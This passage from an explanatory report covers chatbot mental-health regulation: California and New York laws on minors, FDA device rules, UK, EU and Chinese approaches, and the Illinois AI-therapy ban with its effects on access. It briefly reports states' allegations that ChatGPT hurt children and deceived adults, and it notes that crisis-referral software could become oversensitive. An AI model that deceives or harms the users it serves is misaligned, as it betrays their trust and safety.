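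Newsom also signed SB 1119, which will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots and require companies to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (WilmerHale, 2026) adds that companies will need independent safety audits, and that children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue. Audits could address the main weakness of the companies' own figures if the auditors can choose their own tests.

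OpenAI supported SB 1119 and, in a letter to Newsom, praised it for preserving teenagers' access to educational features and responsible uses of memory. The company may sincerely prefer safeguards to a ban, but it also stands to lose much less from them.

New York went further in October 2026 with a law that defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and bans companies from using them with anyone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a violation could lead to damages or the shutdown of the chatbot. States can also use existing consumer protection laws, as eight did earlier in October when they sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

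### Medical devices and other countries

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A company that wants to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression must therefore show the agency evidence that it is safe and effective. A company that promises only "wellness" can usually avoid this requirement, and general-purpose chatbots are sold without medical claims. The agency had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the subject in November 2025.

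This approach tests the products that make the boldest claims, which are not the ones most people use. It can also discourage companies from seeking approval. Woebot, one of the most studied therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the agency's requirements.

Britain's medicines regulator also considers what a product is intended to do. Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the UK because Ash's regulatory status was uncertain. Britain's Online Safety Act also covers some chatbots. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act applies to chatbots that users create and share with others, as they do on some companion apps. Lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for social media, so it fits private conversations with ChatGPT less well.

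The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation and requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. This requirement resembles the American disclosure rules and has the same main weakness, because many people become attached even when they know they are talking to a machine.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed much more detailed rules for AI that imitates human personalities and engages people emotionally. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before minors could use AI for emotional companionship. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. Human takeover would address the limits of automatic referral, but it would require many trained people, and users would have to accept that a stranger might join a conversation they thought was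 private.

### Enforcement and access

There is little evidence so far that these laws have made people safer. Soon after Illinois passed its ban, Rinehart's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (2025) questioned how the state would enforce it. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that officials will investigate when the public complains. Someone who finds a chatbot comforting is unlikely to report it, even if it is making her worse.

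According to the same report, the law had one clear effect: the maker of Ash, the wellbeing chatbot, blocked users in Illinois while it waited to learn what the law required. Nobody has reported what those users did next, but after Ash left the UK, far more of the former users surveyed turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT than to a private therapist. If people in Illinois did the same, the ban moved more of them to these chatbots than to the licensed professionals it was meant to favour.

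From July 2027, California will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because detection has improved, because more users are in distress or because the software has become oversensitive. It also doesn't measure whether the people referred got help.

Critics argue that bans take away support from people who have nothing else. Even supporters of bans acknowledge that mental health care is in short supply. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, notes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. The Assembly committee's *SB 903* (2026) attributes the spread of AI therapy partly to an overburdened system. Supporters think the shortage makes protection more urgent, because people with no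 therapist have nobody to notice when a chatbot gives them bad advice.

The bans leave general-purpose chatbots available to nearly everyone, which weakens the objection about access. But it also means that the bans offer little protection from the chatbots most people use. They may mainly affect therapy chatbots such as Ash, and therapists who want to supervise one. A person in Illinois can still tell ChatGPT about her depression, but her therapist is not allowed to give her a chatbot designed to treat it and then read the conversation.
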